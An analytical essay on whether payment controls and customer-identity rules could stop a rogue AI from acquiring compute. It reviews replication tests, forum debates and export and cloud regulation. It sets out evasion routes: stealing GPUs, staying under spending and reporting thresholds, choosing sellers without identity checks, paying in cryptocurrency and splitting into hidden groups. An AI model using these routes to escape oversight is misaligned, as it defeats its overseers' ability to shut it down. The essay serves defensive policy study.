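# Whether payment controls can keep a rogue AI from getting compute

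## What a rogue AI would need compute for, and where payment comes in

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer or any other operator. Because it is software, it can keep operating only while it has compute, meaning processing capacity for running or training AI models. It could rent or buy compute as companies do, or take compute that belongs to somebody else. Some people who work on AI safety think defenders can fairly easily stop a rogue AI from turning money into compute, even if they cannot stop the crime or freelance work that brought in the money. Others argue that a rogue AI could use stolen accounts and hijacked computers instead of buying compute.

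### What the machines are for

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of the model's network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. After that, anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model. A suitable machine nearly always has one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that also suit AI because they can do huge numbers of similar calculations at the same time.

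Running a model, or inference, means loading its weights into memory and computing answers from them, so the size of the weights file largely sets the minimum hardware. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that the company released for download. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The smaller runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory, which a good home computer can have.

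DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is among the largest models anyone can download, with 1.6 trillion parameters according to the chip maker NVIDIA. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, gives a file size of about 960 GB and a typical set-up of eight data-centre GPUs. One of the guide's configurations allows up to 128 streams of text at once, so one copy of the weights can support many agents working in parallel.

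Training needs far more compute. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the stage that gives a model its general knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, needs much less compute.

These needs can be measured in GPU-hours, each being one graphics processor used for one hour. Running gpt-oss-120b on its single GPU for thirty days takes 720 GPU-hours, and running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight GPUs takes 5,760. Running ten thousand GPUs, fewer than a leading pre-training run uses, for the same period takes 7.2 million. An AI that means to train its own successor therefore needs more than a thousand times as much compute as one that only has to survive, so a defense that barely hinders an AI trying to survive might stop one trying to train a successor.

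### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The usual definition of a self-sustaining rogue AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that previously went by the name ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

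- earn an income, from freelance jobs or cybercrime, for instance;
- turn "money or other resources" into additional compute;
- set up copies of its weights and supporting software on further machines, and improve itself;
- recognize when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The words "or other resources" already allow for a system that never pays for anything. The ability to change strategy matters just as much, because a system that has it may try another route when one is closed. Criminologists call this displacement. The ability is easy to overlook, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), for example, restates METR's list without the item on changing strategy and treats copying as the essential step.

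METR was mostly concerned with what happens after copies exist. Kinniment and colleagues argue that a system with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies could spend its money and resources on further copies, faster computation, fine-tuning itself and possibly training more advanced successors. All of these require compute, in amounts ranging from the bottom of the GPU-hour scale to the top.

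The definition does not require that the AI be able to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this out on purpose because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody else had leaked or stolen the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights must be leaked or stolen before the AI can run a copy of itself on a rented GPU.

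### A copy of itself, or the use of another model

A hijacked server can hold a rogue AI's weights just as well as a rented server with the same GPUs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a controlled test at Palisade Research, in which open-weight models installed themselves on new machines with one or two GPUs. Each successful copy had the full weights and ran without depending on anything outside its machine.

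Claude and GPT models also took part, but the testers reached them over the internet through their developers' interfaces, and the models had no means of transferring their own weights. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from another company, so a successful run left Qwen running on the new machine rather than a copy of Claude or GPT.

A hosted model is another company's model, which customers use over the internet through an account or an API key (an API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program calls on another). Customers send text and get text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A rogue AI with a stolen key could have a stronger model write code for it or plan its next moves, which could help it a lot. Unlike the AI's own weights, though, the hosted model could not be copied or moved elsewhere, and the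 AI would lose access once the provider or the key's owner revoked the key.

The distinction is less clear when a stolen key gives access to the model the rogue AI is built on. All four agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested used a small program on a virtual machine, which sent each step to GPT-4 or Claude over an API and carried out the reply. An agent like that could keep running on stolen keys without a GPU of its own. But it would be running on its developer's machines, and the developer could switch it off, so it would fit the description of a rogue AI only as long as nobody noticed.

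### The paid route

The paid route means renting or buying compute, whatever the source of the money. A rogue AI that rents a server with a stolen card is using this route, because a seller still has to accept the payment. A payment control is a check or block on the transfer of money for compute, such as card screening or limits on cryptocurrency. The paid route has six steps, and payment controls affect some more than others.

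| Step | What it involves | Where a payment control can act |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Earning, stealing or receiving money | Only indirectly: a bank or exchange may freeze the money before it goes anywhere |
| A way to pay | A card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet | Card issuers, banks and exchanges can refuse the customer or limit transfers |
| An account | Registration with a cloud company, GPU marketplace or hardware seller | The seller can screen the card at sign-up |
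| An identity check | The seller verifies who the customer is | A separate control, though it can tie the payment to a person or company |
| A machine | The seller starts the server or ships the hardware | The seller or bank can stop the deposit or first charge |
| A recurring bill | Rent by the hour or month, or power and space for hardware the AI has bought | Each new charge is another chance to stop |

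Identity checks are often called KYC, for "know your customer". Sellers can combine them with payment controls or use either alone. For example, a seller may require a passport but accept any form of payment, or screen cards closely without asking for the customer's name.

Renting exposes the AI to payment controls each time a bill comes due. A card that worked on the first day can be declined on the thirtieth, and then the copy on that server goes down unless the AI has another server ready. Buying hardware limits this risk to a single purchase, after which a block by the seller comes too late. But somebody has to take delivery of the hardware, plug it in and pay for electricity. A person or company acting for the AI could do this, as well as any other step in the table.

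Several assessments have found that AI models struggle with identity checks. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud access, one of the steps in self-replication. Grey and Segerie's survey of AI dangers, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), reports that models still fell short on the same checks, on setting up deployments that last, and on getting past realistic security. Newer models have since overtaken the ones assessed, so these findings are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of whether they remain.

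The early tests also provide limited evidence about whether agents can open accounts. Agents in 2023 often failed to open accounts with web services, so Kinniment and colleagues gave them the credentials for most tasks. They provided a working Amazon cloud account for the task of setting up a small language model on a rented server, and a debit card for another task. One task did require a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments, which tests whether an agent can arrange a way to pay, but not whether a seller of compute would accept Bitcoin.

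### The unpaid routes

Unpaid routes get compute by theft or hijacking, with no payment by the user. There are several, and they yield different things:

- A stolen cloud account lets an intruder rent machines on the victim's bill, and those machines can hold the rogue AI's own weights.
- LLMjacking, or token jacking, is the use of stolen credentials to run hosted models at the victim's expense, so it yields another model's work and no copy.
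- A hijacked server or personal computer can run an intruder's software without its owner's knowledge, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency (cryptojacking).
- A botnet, a large set of compromised devices under one controller, offers great numbers, though a device such as a home router has nowhere near the memory that even a small language model needs.
- An AI that already works inside a company could turn the company's own machines to purposes that nobody approved.

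The last of these depends on what the company has connected the AI to. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities, such as creating new computing resources or copying out weights, that a customer service chatbot lacks. A sympathetic human could also donate machine time. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might want to free AI systems from restrictions, but say it is very uncertain how common such motives are.

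"Unpaid" here only means that the user does not pay. When someone uses a stolen cloud account or key, the victim gets the bill. Card screening is little help because the card on file is genuine and has a good history. A spend cap, which limits how much an account or key can consume before it stops, can still work because it applies regardless of who pays. Hijacking a computer creates no such bill, but it uses some extra electricity and slows the machine.

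### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about payment controls may be defending different claims, and the same evidence can settle one of them while barely touching another.

Companies pay for nearly all the compute they use, but it doesn't follow that getting compute always requires payment. That claim is false if even one intruder, human or AI, has run a model on a machine without paying for it, however small the machine or short the run.

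*Payment is necessary for large or lasting compute.* Small thefts, however many, are consistent with this claim. A theft that reached a serious scale or went on for a long time before anyone stopped it would be evidence against it, so the useful measurements are GPU-hours and days. The claim also needs a figure for "large", because it could be true of the millions of GPU-hours in a training run but false of the 5,760 a month needed to run one big model. "Lasting" is ambiguous too, because an AI that moves to a new stolen machine every few days might keep running for a long time even if each theft is short.

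Payment is irrelevant only if a rogue AI that cannot pay can get as much compute by other means, keep it as long, and run no greater risk of being found. Showing that unpaid routes exist is therefore not enough, and cases of stolen compute support the claim only if the thefts are large and lasting enough to replace what money would have bought. Stolen access to hosted models is weaker evidence than the number of cases might suggest, because an AI that needs hardware to run its own weights cannot get it that way.

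Weak payment controls make it easy for a rogue AI to pay for compute, but they don't show that payment is irrelevant. If the AI can rent GPUs from a seller that doesn't check its customers, it may well choose to pay. Whether the AI could still obtain any if the seller started checking depends on how easily it could get compute without paying.

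## The arguments over whether paying is the hard part

Much of the published argument about payment is in the comments on one post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers. In that post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) complained that hardly anyone was preparing for rogue AIs that could sustain themselves. He described an AI replicating much as a cloud customer would, by opening an account, paying for a machine and installing its weights there. He therefore thought that one of the main variables was whether it could pay for GPUs. His readers argued over whether it could earn enough, whether it could survive being hunted, whether sellers could refuse it, and whether it would need to pay at all. They offered little data, so their conclusions depend a lot on how skilled they assume the AI to be and how much compute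 they think it would try to get.

### Earning more than a GPU costs

Segerie gave the example of a GPU that costs $1 an hour. If an AI can earn that much continuously and without help, he wrote, the result is "something like an exponential process", although he expected the number of copies to level off at some point. However, an AI that earns exactly $1 an hour can only keep itself running. It needs a surplus to copy itself, and a larger surplus lets it do so faster.

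Suppose each new copy runs on one GPU and needs a month's rent, $720, in reserve before it starts. After paying its own rent of $1 an hour, a copy that earns $1.10 an hour takes 300 days to save that much, while one that earns $2 an hour takes 30. If defenders shut down the average copy before it has saved enough, the number of copies falls, even though every copy makes a profit while it runs.

One commenter replied that competition would remove the surplus. Companies could run the same kind of AI under human control, and they would keep renting more compute as long as it was profitable. This would lower the price of AI work or raise the price of compute until an AI earned no more than it cost to run.

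Two years later the same dispute came up in the comments on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* (2026), a LessWrong post that imagines the internet flooded with agents that pay their own running costs. Its author gives roughly a 35% chance that something vaguely like this happens within a few years, and thinks the agents would need to be only slightly better than the best closed models of the time. One commenter doubted that such agents would cover their costs, because the best models are expensive to run. Another argued that a company gets its compute, storage and electricity more cheaply and already has customers, so it could start a new AI worker for less than a lone AI pays to keep running.

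That last argument goes further than the 2024 one. If competition only brings the surplus down to zero, rogue AIs stop multiplying, but the existing copies can still pay for their compute. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts something similar for lawful work, with so many agents competing for online odd jobs that the pay provides only "subsistence". A rogue AI would run at a loss only if its compute cost more than its competitors' did. That seems likely enough, since it would struggle to get long contracts or bulk discounts and might have to pay extra to a seller who asks no questions. Payment controls could raise its costs further even if they didn't stop every purchase.

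The break-even point may also rise. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better AI will make compute more expensive. If an AI running on one H100, a common data-centre GPU, could do a software engineer's job, Patel estimates that the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year. That is more than $28 an hour, 15 times the current spot price of about $1.90. A rogue AI as good as an engineer could still afford this, but a weaker model earning $5 an hour from each GPU, which more than covers the rent today, could not. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots do most of the work of producing chips.

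Crime is the main objection to the competition argument. A commenter under *The Agentic Clusterfuck* pointed out that honest companies, however many AIs they run, won't use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. *On the Loose* expects many self-supporting agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. The commenter who thought companies would undercut a lone AI also addressed crime, arguing that drug cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own criminal AIs with the same advantages on a smaller scale. That would work only if these groups expanded until fraud barely covered the cost of the compute behind it, and the commenter gives no evidence that they would. So competition is a good reason to doubt that rogue AIs could multiply on honest earnings, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could do it by stealing.

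### Keeping up and staying hidden

An AI that can pay for compute still has to keep people from switching it off. A skeptic in the 2024 discussion thought this would confine rogue AIs to the fringes of society. They would have to evade constant efforts to find them while improving as fast as the leading AI companies' systems, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would also have to deceive the police and withstand public scrutiny. The skeptic was talking about systems at or slightly above human level, and accepted that a superintelligent AI could do all of this.

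Whether a rogue AI needs to keep up with AI companies depends on its ambitions. One that only wants to persist, or to live off fraud, doesn't have to match anybody's research. Even one with larger ambitions might not have to match the companies' present speed. Another commenter worried that if governments and companies deliberately slowed AI development, rogue AIs would carry on. The commenter argued that rogue projects would be harder to stop than ordinary ones because they have no employees for the authorities to trace, and guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

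The skeptic replied that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to cut rogue AIs off from most of their compute. The other commenter accepted that this would reduce the risk, but thought cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than the slowdown. Neither suggested that a rogue AI would catch up with the companies while they were going at full speed.

The argument from pursuit could apply even to a single copy, but it assumes that people will actually pursue the AI. One commenter put the chance of a very cautious response, in which humanity hunts down all autonomous AIs, at around 60%, which leaves a large chance of a half-hearted effort. Another thought that even a determined hunt might fail, because a rogue AI could split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security, so discovering one wouldn't expose the others. Insurgencies and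 criminal hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate for similar reasons.

*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a LessWrong post about agents that spread by copying their instruction files while still relying on a hosted model, cites the case of Emotet, a malicious program that had infected computers around the world. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop it, but within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, which a rogue AI may not have, but the case suggests that a large, well-organized police operation can fail to stop a program permanently.

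Being pursued may also be a bigger problem for an AI that steals compute than for one that pays for it. In a separate LessWrong discussion about what Amazon would do if a rogue AI were running on its cloud, one commenter expected staff to act fast when somebody used a lot of resources and didn't pay, and to take less interest in a paying customer with an odd workload. Another commenter thought the way to get Amazon to act was through Visa and Mastercard, since every business depends on payment processors. If both are right, paying makes an AI less conspicuous at first, but also gives defenders a few large companies to pressure once they know what they are looking for.

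### Whether sellers can be closed off

The skeptic of 2024 also gave the clearest statement of the view that payment is a rogue AI's weak point. When someone suggested that rogue AIs would have vast amounts of skilled labor, the skeptic answered that more labor would make them easier to detect, and asked whether the AIs were supposed to make money from crime and then buy compute legitimately. The skeptic thought the crime would be hard to stop, but the "paying for compute" part would be "relatively easy to stop".

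The skeptic doesn't say who would stop it or how. Given the skeptic's earlier remarks about coordination, "relatively easy" probably describes what governments and sellers could do if they were alarmed and working together. That is easier to defend than the claim that the card checks of 2024 would have been enough. It also depends on sellers being few enough, or visible enough, for somebody to supervise them.

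Another commenter disagreed, arguing that untracked GPUs, from gaming cards to data-centre chips, were spread all over the world, and that many places sold or rented them with minimal identity checks. A rogue AI with money could get people to buy them on its behalf or to set up what looked like ordinary AI start-ups. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep looser ones to attract AI talent. Supervising data centres wouldn't be enough either, because a machine that only runs a model uses so little power that it could sit in an ordinary office building. The commenter thought parts of this would be challenging but that none of it would require superhuman ability.

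Somebody else added that they had rented three eight-GPU servers the week before without any identity check. The servers used H100s, so they could have held 24 copies of gpt-oss-120b, one on each GPU, and thirty days' rent would have bought 17,280 GPU-hours. The anecdote is good evidence that some sellers didn't ask who their customers were. But this customer was a person who mentioned no difficulty with paying, so the anecdote doesn't show whether the same seller would have accepted a stolen card or noticed that software was using it.

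Larger models would make the purchase more conspicuous. One commenter supposed that a future model's weights took up 5 terabytes even after heavy compression, and estimated that it would need eight to twelve such servers, or 64 to 96 GPUs. Another commenter's rough calculation found that ordinary data-centre connections between the servers would be borderline. Running one copy for thirty days would take about 46,000 to 69,000 GPU-hours. A seller is more likely to scrutinise an order of that size than an order for a single GPU, although many legitimate companies place larger ones.

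Most later writers also doubt that anyone could close the market completely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, a group of linked machines that no authority watches. This is because frontier models are relatively small. The paper focuses mainly on people who run leaked or released weights, but a rogue AI would need the same hardware.

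*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) calls acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from being able to acquire resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. For compute, that is true only while someone with GPUs accepts cryptocurrency. People who think payment is easy to stop want to remove such sellers from the market, and the paper doesn't show that this couldn't be done.

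*Personality Self-Replicators* is more cautious. It lists cutting off an agent's money as one of several ways to shut it down. It judges that cards would be fairly simple to block but that cryptocurrency would be harder, because agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones, though the author is unsure about this. The post suggests that financial companies consider stricter identity checks when they detect an agent using their services. The agents it describes run on hosted models, so they need only a small server, which some hosts provide free. A payment control might therefore not affect them until the free service ran out or they had to pay for the model.

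Sellers may also prefer not to turn a rogue AI away. In Ånestrand's (2025) fictional *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud company notices large cryptocurrency payments and memory-hungry workloads, and realizes that the customer is probably a very capable AI. Instead of reporting it, the company or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them. Governments later require cloud companies to check customers' identities thoroughly, and the companies object because rogue AIs are such good customers. The checks hinder the AIs, but many get past them with human help or by hacking, and the rogue AI population reaches about a million. The story is fiction, so it can't show that any of this would happen, but it makes a fair point that a control run by sellers works badly when they profit from the customers it is meant to exclude.

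Even in Ånestrand's story, the early rogue AIs don't have enough compute to improve themselves meaningfully. In 2024, the commenter who listed many ways to buy GPUs similarly conceded that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and that the AIs' position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer and better chips more carefully. The commenter claimed only that rogue AIs of about human ability might be difficult to eliminate completely, even if the world made a concerted effort, and not that they could get 5% of the world's GPUs or as many as a well-funded legitimate company.

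The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. The skeptic mostly argued that rogue AIs couldn't grow into rivals of the leading companies, and the reply was mostly that some of them would survive. Both can be true, because surviving takes much less compute than competing with those companies.

### Stealing compute instead

Everything so far assumes that the AI pays for its compute. One commenter under the 2024 post thought a rogue AI might end up with more compute than the AI companies, especially if the companies obeyed the law and the AI stole whatever it could. If the AI was good at hacking, they wrote, it could take more than 90% of the internet. Someone else added that such an AI could also steal the companies' research, so it wouldn't need to improve itself.

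The 90% figure is a guess, and it doesn't measure usable compute. Most devices can't run a large model, so an AI could control nearly all of the internet and still have fewer suitable GPUs than one big company. The figure also assumes extraordinary hacking ability. The skeptic partly agreed on this point, saying that most humans could buy compute, whereas the more plausible dangers involved expert-level or superhuman hacking. After an objection, the skeptic accepted that self-replication would take at least the skill of a decent software engineer. So the claim that payment is easy to stop was meant only for AIs too weak to break into well-defended data centres, and how many AIs that includes depends on how much skill it takes to steal compute.

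Tests since then suggest that taking over poorly defended machines doesn't require superhuman skill. Clark describes a prototype, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that spread through a test network and ran its model on the GPUs of the machines it had taken over. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fit on one GPU. Air and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents.

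The prototype prompted more argument in 2026, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*. One commenter expected that an AI with strong enough hacking skills would target data centres first, and imagined it running attacks from 100,000 stolen H200s, a more recent data-centre GPU. Over thirty days, these would provide 72 million GPU-hours, ten times as many as a cluster of ten thousand GPUs. But the commenter conceded that a hundred simultaneous attacks on large companies would be noticed very fast. The AI would have to steal more compute before anyone reacted.

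The post acknowledges that a running model is conspicuous because it uses a lot of processing power and sometimes a lot of network traffic. An AI could take less compute and work more slowly, which makes detection less likely but gives the owners longer to find it. Theft therefore has a scale problem too. The more compute an AI takes from one owner, the more likely that owner is to notice, but spreading the theft across many owners means breaking into many more places.

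A LessWrong writer who answered the post the next day thought theft would stay small, because GPUs that can run the best models are too valuable for their owners to neglect for long. The writer expected a company that found intruders in its data centre to switch it off, reset everything and start again. Someone objected that the writer's economic arguments, such as the one about bulk discounts for big companies, don't apply to an AI that steals its compute. The reply was that theft gets harder as compute gets more expensive, because owners who could be renting out their machines have more reason to check what is running on them. Another commenter pointed out that this does little to secure home and office computers with good graphics cards, which can run smaller models and which people often leave badly protected.

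The writer forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the compute used to run AI models, unless the leading companies neglected their own security or were forced to keep their best models out of use, including for defense. That would reassure people who worry that rogue AIs could rival those companies. It would be much less reassuring to people who want to eliminate rogue AIs, because 1% of every million GPUs in use is 10,000, enough to run 10,000 copies of gpt-oss-120b.

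## How well payment controls work in practice

Many financial checks apply only above a certain sum, so whether they would catch a rogue AI depends partly on how much it needs to spend, and keeping a single copy running doesn't cost much.

### The bill for one copy

Air and colleagues give cloud prices for the hardware in their self-replication tests. Their smaller models ran on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. Their largest open-weight model needed two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. At those prices, an AI that kept one copy running without a break would pay:

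| Period | One A100 | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $24 to $48 | $120 to $192 |
| Thirty days | $720 to $1,440 | $3,600 to $5,760 |
| One year (8,760 hours) | $8,760 to $17,520 | $43,800 to $70,080 |

A buyer who shops around might pay less. Two H100s would cost about $33,300 a year at the spot price Clark reported, about $1.90 an hour each.

Rent isn't the only expense. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that earn money and spend it on their own operation. In their model, an agent supports itself over some period if its expected revenue is at least as large as its costs:

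$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools and services, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and wasting effort on attempts that fail. When an AI runs its own weights on a rented GPU, the rent covers most of the cost of running the model and of renting servers and storage. The table therefore gives a minimum.

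There is a little evidence that agents can earn enough to rent an A100, which costs $168 to $336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in one week. That would have paid the rent at the lower end, with about $30 left for other costs. They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to an acceptable standard. But even in 2025, an agent needed only one narrow job it could do reliably to cover the rent, and agents have improved a lot since then.

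A bank that reviewed every payment over $10,000 would never review the rent for one copy of an AI, because even a month on two H100s costs less than $6,000. Adding up each customer's payments would work better. The rent for two H100s would pass $10,000 in the second or third month. The rent for one A100 would take about seven months at $2 an hour, and more than a year at $1 an hour. An AI that split its spending between sellers would take even longer to reach the limit, unless the sellers or their banks compared records.

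Large-sum checks are better suited to stopping a rogue AI from training a successor than from running scattered copies of itself. Renting ten thousand H100s at $1.90 an hour for thirty days would cost about $13.7 million, and a seller would normally want a contract with a named company before committing that much hardware. Running a thousand scattered copies on A100s would cost $8.8 million to $17.5 million a year, but the seller of any one machine would see only a customer spending $24 to $48 a day.

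### What sellers ask for

The biggest cloud providers, such as Amazon, usually require a payment card and a phone number to open an account. They also tend to start new customers with a small quota of GPUs, often zero, and customers who want more have to ask. These quotas limit how much compute someone can get with a stolen card before the provider reviews the account, although they aren't payment controls themselves.

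Smaller clouds that specialize in GPUs compete on price and speed. Many let a customer load credit by card and start a machine within minutes, though they generally sell large clusters by contract. Marketplaces rent out machines from many owners, and their rules vary the most. Some accept cryptocurrency and ask for very little information about the customer. The LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier rented 24 H100s in 2024 without an identity check, so even a fairly large order didn't always prompt one.

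A seller that takes only cards benefits from the issuing bank's checks, since the bank had to identify its customer and can decline a suspicious charge. These checks don't prove that the person or program using the card is the cardholder, but they link the account to a real person who may notice the charge. A seller that accepts cryptocurrency directly doesn't get these checks and learns only that the money has arrived.

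Sellers have a stronger financial reason to screen customers who pay by card than customers who pay in cryptocurrency. Banks can reverse a charge to a stolen card, which leaves the seller unpaid for GPU time it has already supplied. Sellers screen card payments largely to avoid these losses. Cryptocurrency transactions are irreversible, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains. A seller paid in advance with stolen cryptocurrency can usually keep it, so the risk of fraud losses gives that seller little reason to find out who the customer is. Sellers who take cryptocurrency would probably need another reason to check, such as a law or pressure from their own bank.

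Some computing networks have no central owner. *Ratio1* (2025), a paper promoting one such network, points out that Amazon can and will suspend accounts for hosting illegal content or launching attacks, but that it is unclear what happens in such cases on the decentralized networks the paper examined. Ratio1 itself checks the identity of the people who supply machines and can remove those who fall short of its standards. These checks protect customers from dishonest suppliers, but they wouldn't identify a rogue AI that joined as a customer.

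According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies already record the type and number of chips each customer uses, the hours, the power draw and the network traffic, because they need this information to run their business. A seller could see from these records that an account runs one model day and night, but so do the accounts of thousands of ordinary companies. Without an identity check or a complaint, the seller would have little to distinguish a rogue AI's account from theirs.

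### The law on identifying customers

The United States came close to requiring identity checks for cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The bureau said in its announcement that these companies and their foreign resellers would have to set up customer identification programs and collect "Know Your Customer" information. That information would have included how a customer paid and where the money came from, according to *Cloud Services Compliance*, a law firm's summary by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues. The rule would therefore have tied each payment to a person or company, which card screening does only indirectly.

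As far as public trackers show, the Commerce Department never finished its proposed rule requiring cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gave the rule's status as "processing consultation" two years later. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also describes the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, only told the department to propose the checks, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is therefore wrong to say that the order imposed the checks and so set a working precedent.

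The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed the proposed rule, arguing that programs to deter abuse, built on good cybersecurity practice, would work better than collecting customers' identities. The Chamber represents companies that would have borne the cost, but its argument has some force in the case of a rogue AI. The rule targeted foreign customers, so an AI posing as an American company might have avoided the closest scrutiny. A program that looked for suspicious behavior wouldn't depend on the customer's claimed nationality.

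Export law has since gone further than cloud law. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, meaning their use in somebody else's data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters of advanced chips need a license if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

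That presumption gives data centres worldwide a strong reason to learn who owns their customers, since they may otherwise find it hard to buy chips. An earlier measure, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, set conditions for certain chip exports to China. One requires the recipient to have "rigorous" customer checks that prevent unauthorized remote access.

The November rule still barely affects small customers. Its threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the bureau's measure of combined processing performance. That equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A customer could run 750 copies of gpt-oss-120b on that many H100s, or use 540,000 GPU-hours in thirty days, without passing the threshold. The threshold also counts only computing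 power for companies from the listed countries, so computing power that a rogue AI got through a front company elsewhere wouldn't count. The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that Congress never passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the bureau clear authority over remote access, and finds it unclear whether the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule.

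Governments could ask for more detailed records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies work out each customer's total compute and report it to the bureau or to accredited auditors twice a year. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{Compute} = \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

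An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision common in AI work. Two of them running at full speed for a year would do about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Executive Order 14110 asked developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than 1,500 times as many. A threshold near that level would miss a single copy running on two H100s. Reports twice a year would also be slow, since a copy could start and finish several months' work between them.

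Both papers note that a customer can stay below a limit by dividing its work among several cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the companies would need to share information, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for warnings when a customer reaches certain fractions of a limit. These measures would help against an AI assembling a training cluster. An AI trying only to keep one copy of itself running doesn't need to divide its work, because it is already far below any limit in these proposals. To catch it, cloud companies would have to check every customer who rents a GPU, a burden that would fall mostly on students, researchers and small companies.

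### Why an agent might need cryptocurrency

Qu and colleagues expect self-supporting agents to rely on cryptocurrency because an agent has no legal identity and would find it hard to get a bank account. A cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its secret keys, and nobody can switch it off at the protocol level. An agent could receive its earnings in the wallet and spend them on hosted models, servers and storage without asking a bank. Qu and colleagues report that some services selling access to hosted models already accept cryptocurrency, and that cloud services accepting it are emerging. New payment standards may make this easier. One, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against ordinary money.

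An AI could also pay without cryptocurrency, by using a human accomplice's bank account or somebody else's identity. Marino and Juels also describe products from established payment companies that let an agent buy things on a consumer's behalf. If such an agent escaped its owner's control, it might still have a working card. The owner would still get the statement and could cancel the card, so this access to money probably wouldn't last long. An AI without an accomplice, a stolen identity or an inattentive owner would have a much greater need for a cryptocurrency wallet.

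Defenders could act at several points against a rogue AI that depended on cryptocurrency. Governments can regulate what Marino and Juels call on- and off-ramps, the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services. A GPU seller that accepts cryptocurrency is an off-ramp by this definition. A government could require that seller to identify its customers without controlling the whole blockchain, the shared record on which a cryptocurrency runs.

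Stablecoin issuers can block an address or freeze the money in it. Most blockchains are public, so once investigators have linked an address to a rogue AI, they can often follow the AI's payments to the sellers it uses. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze funds, but its payments are public too.

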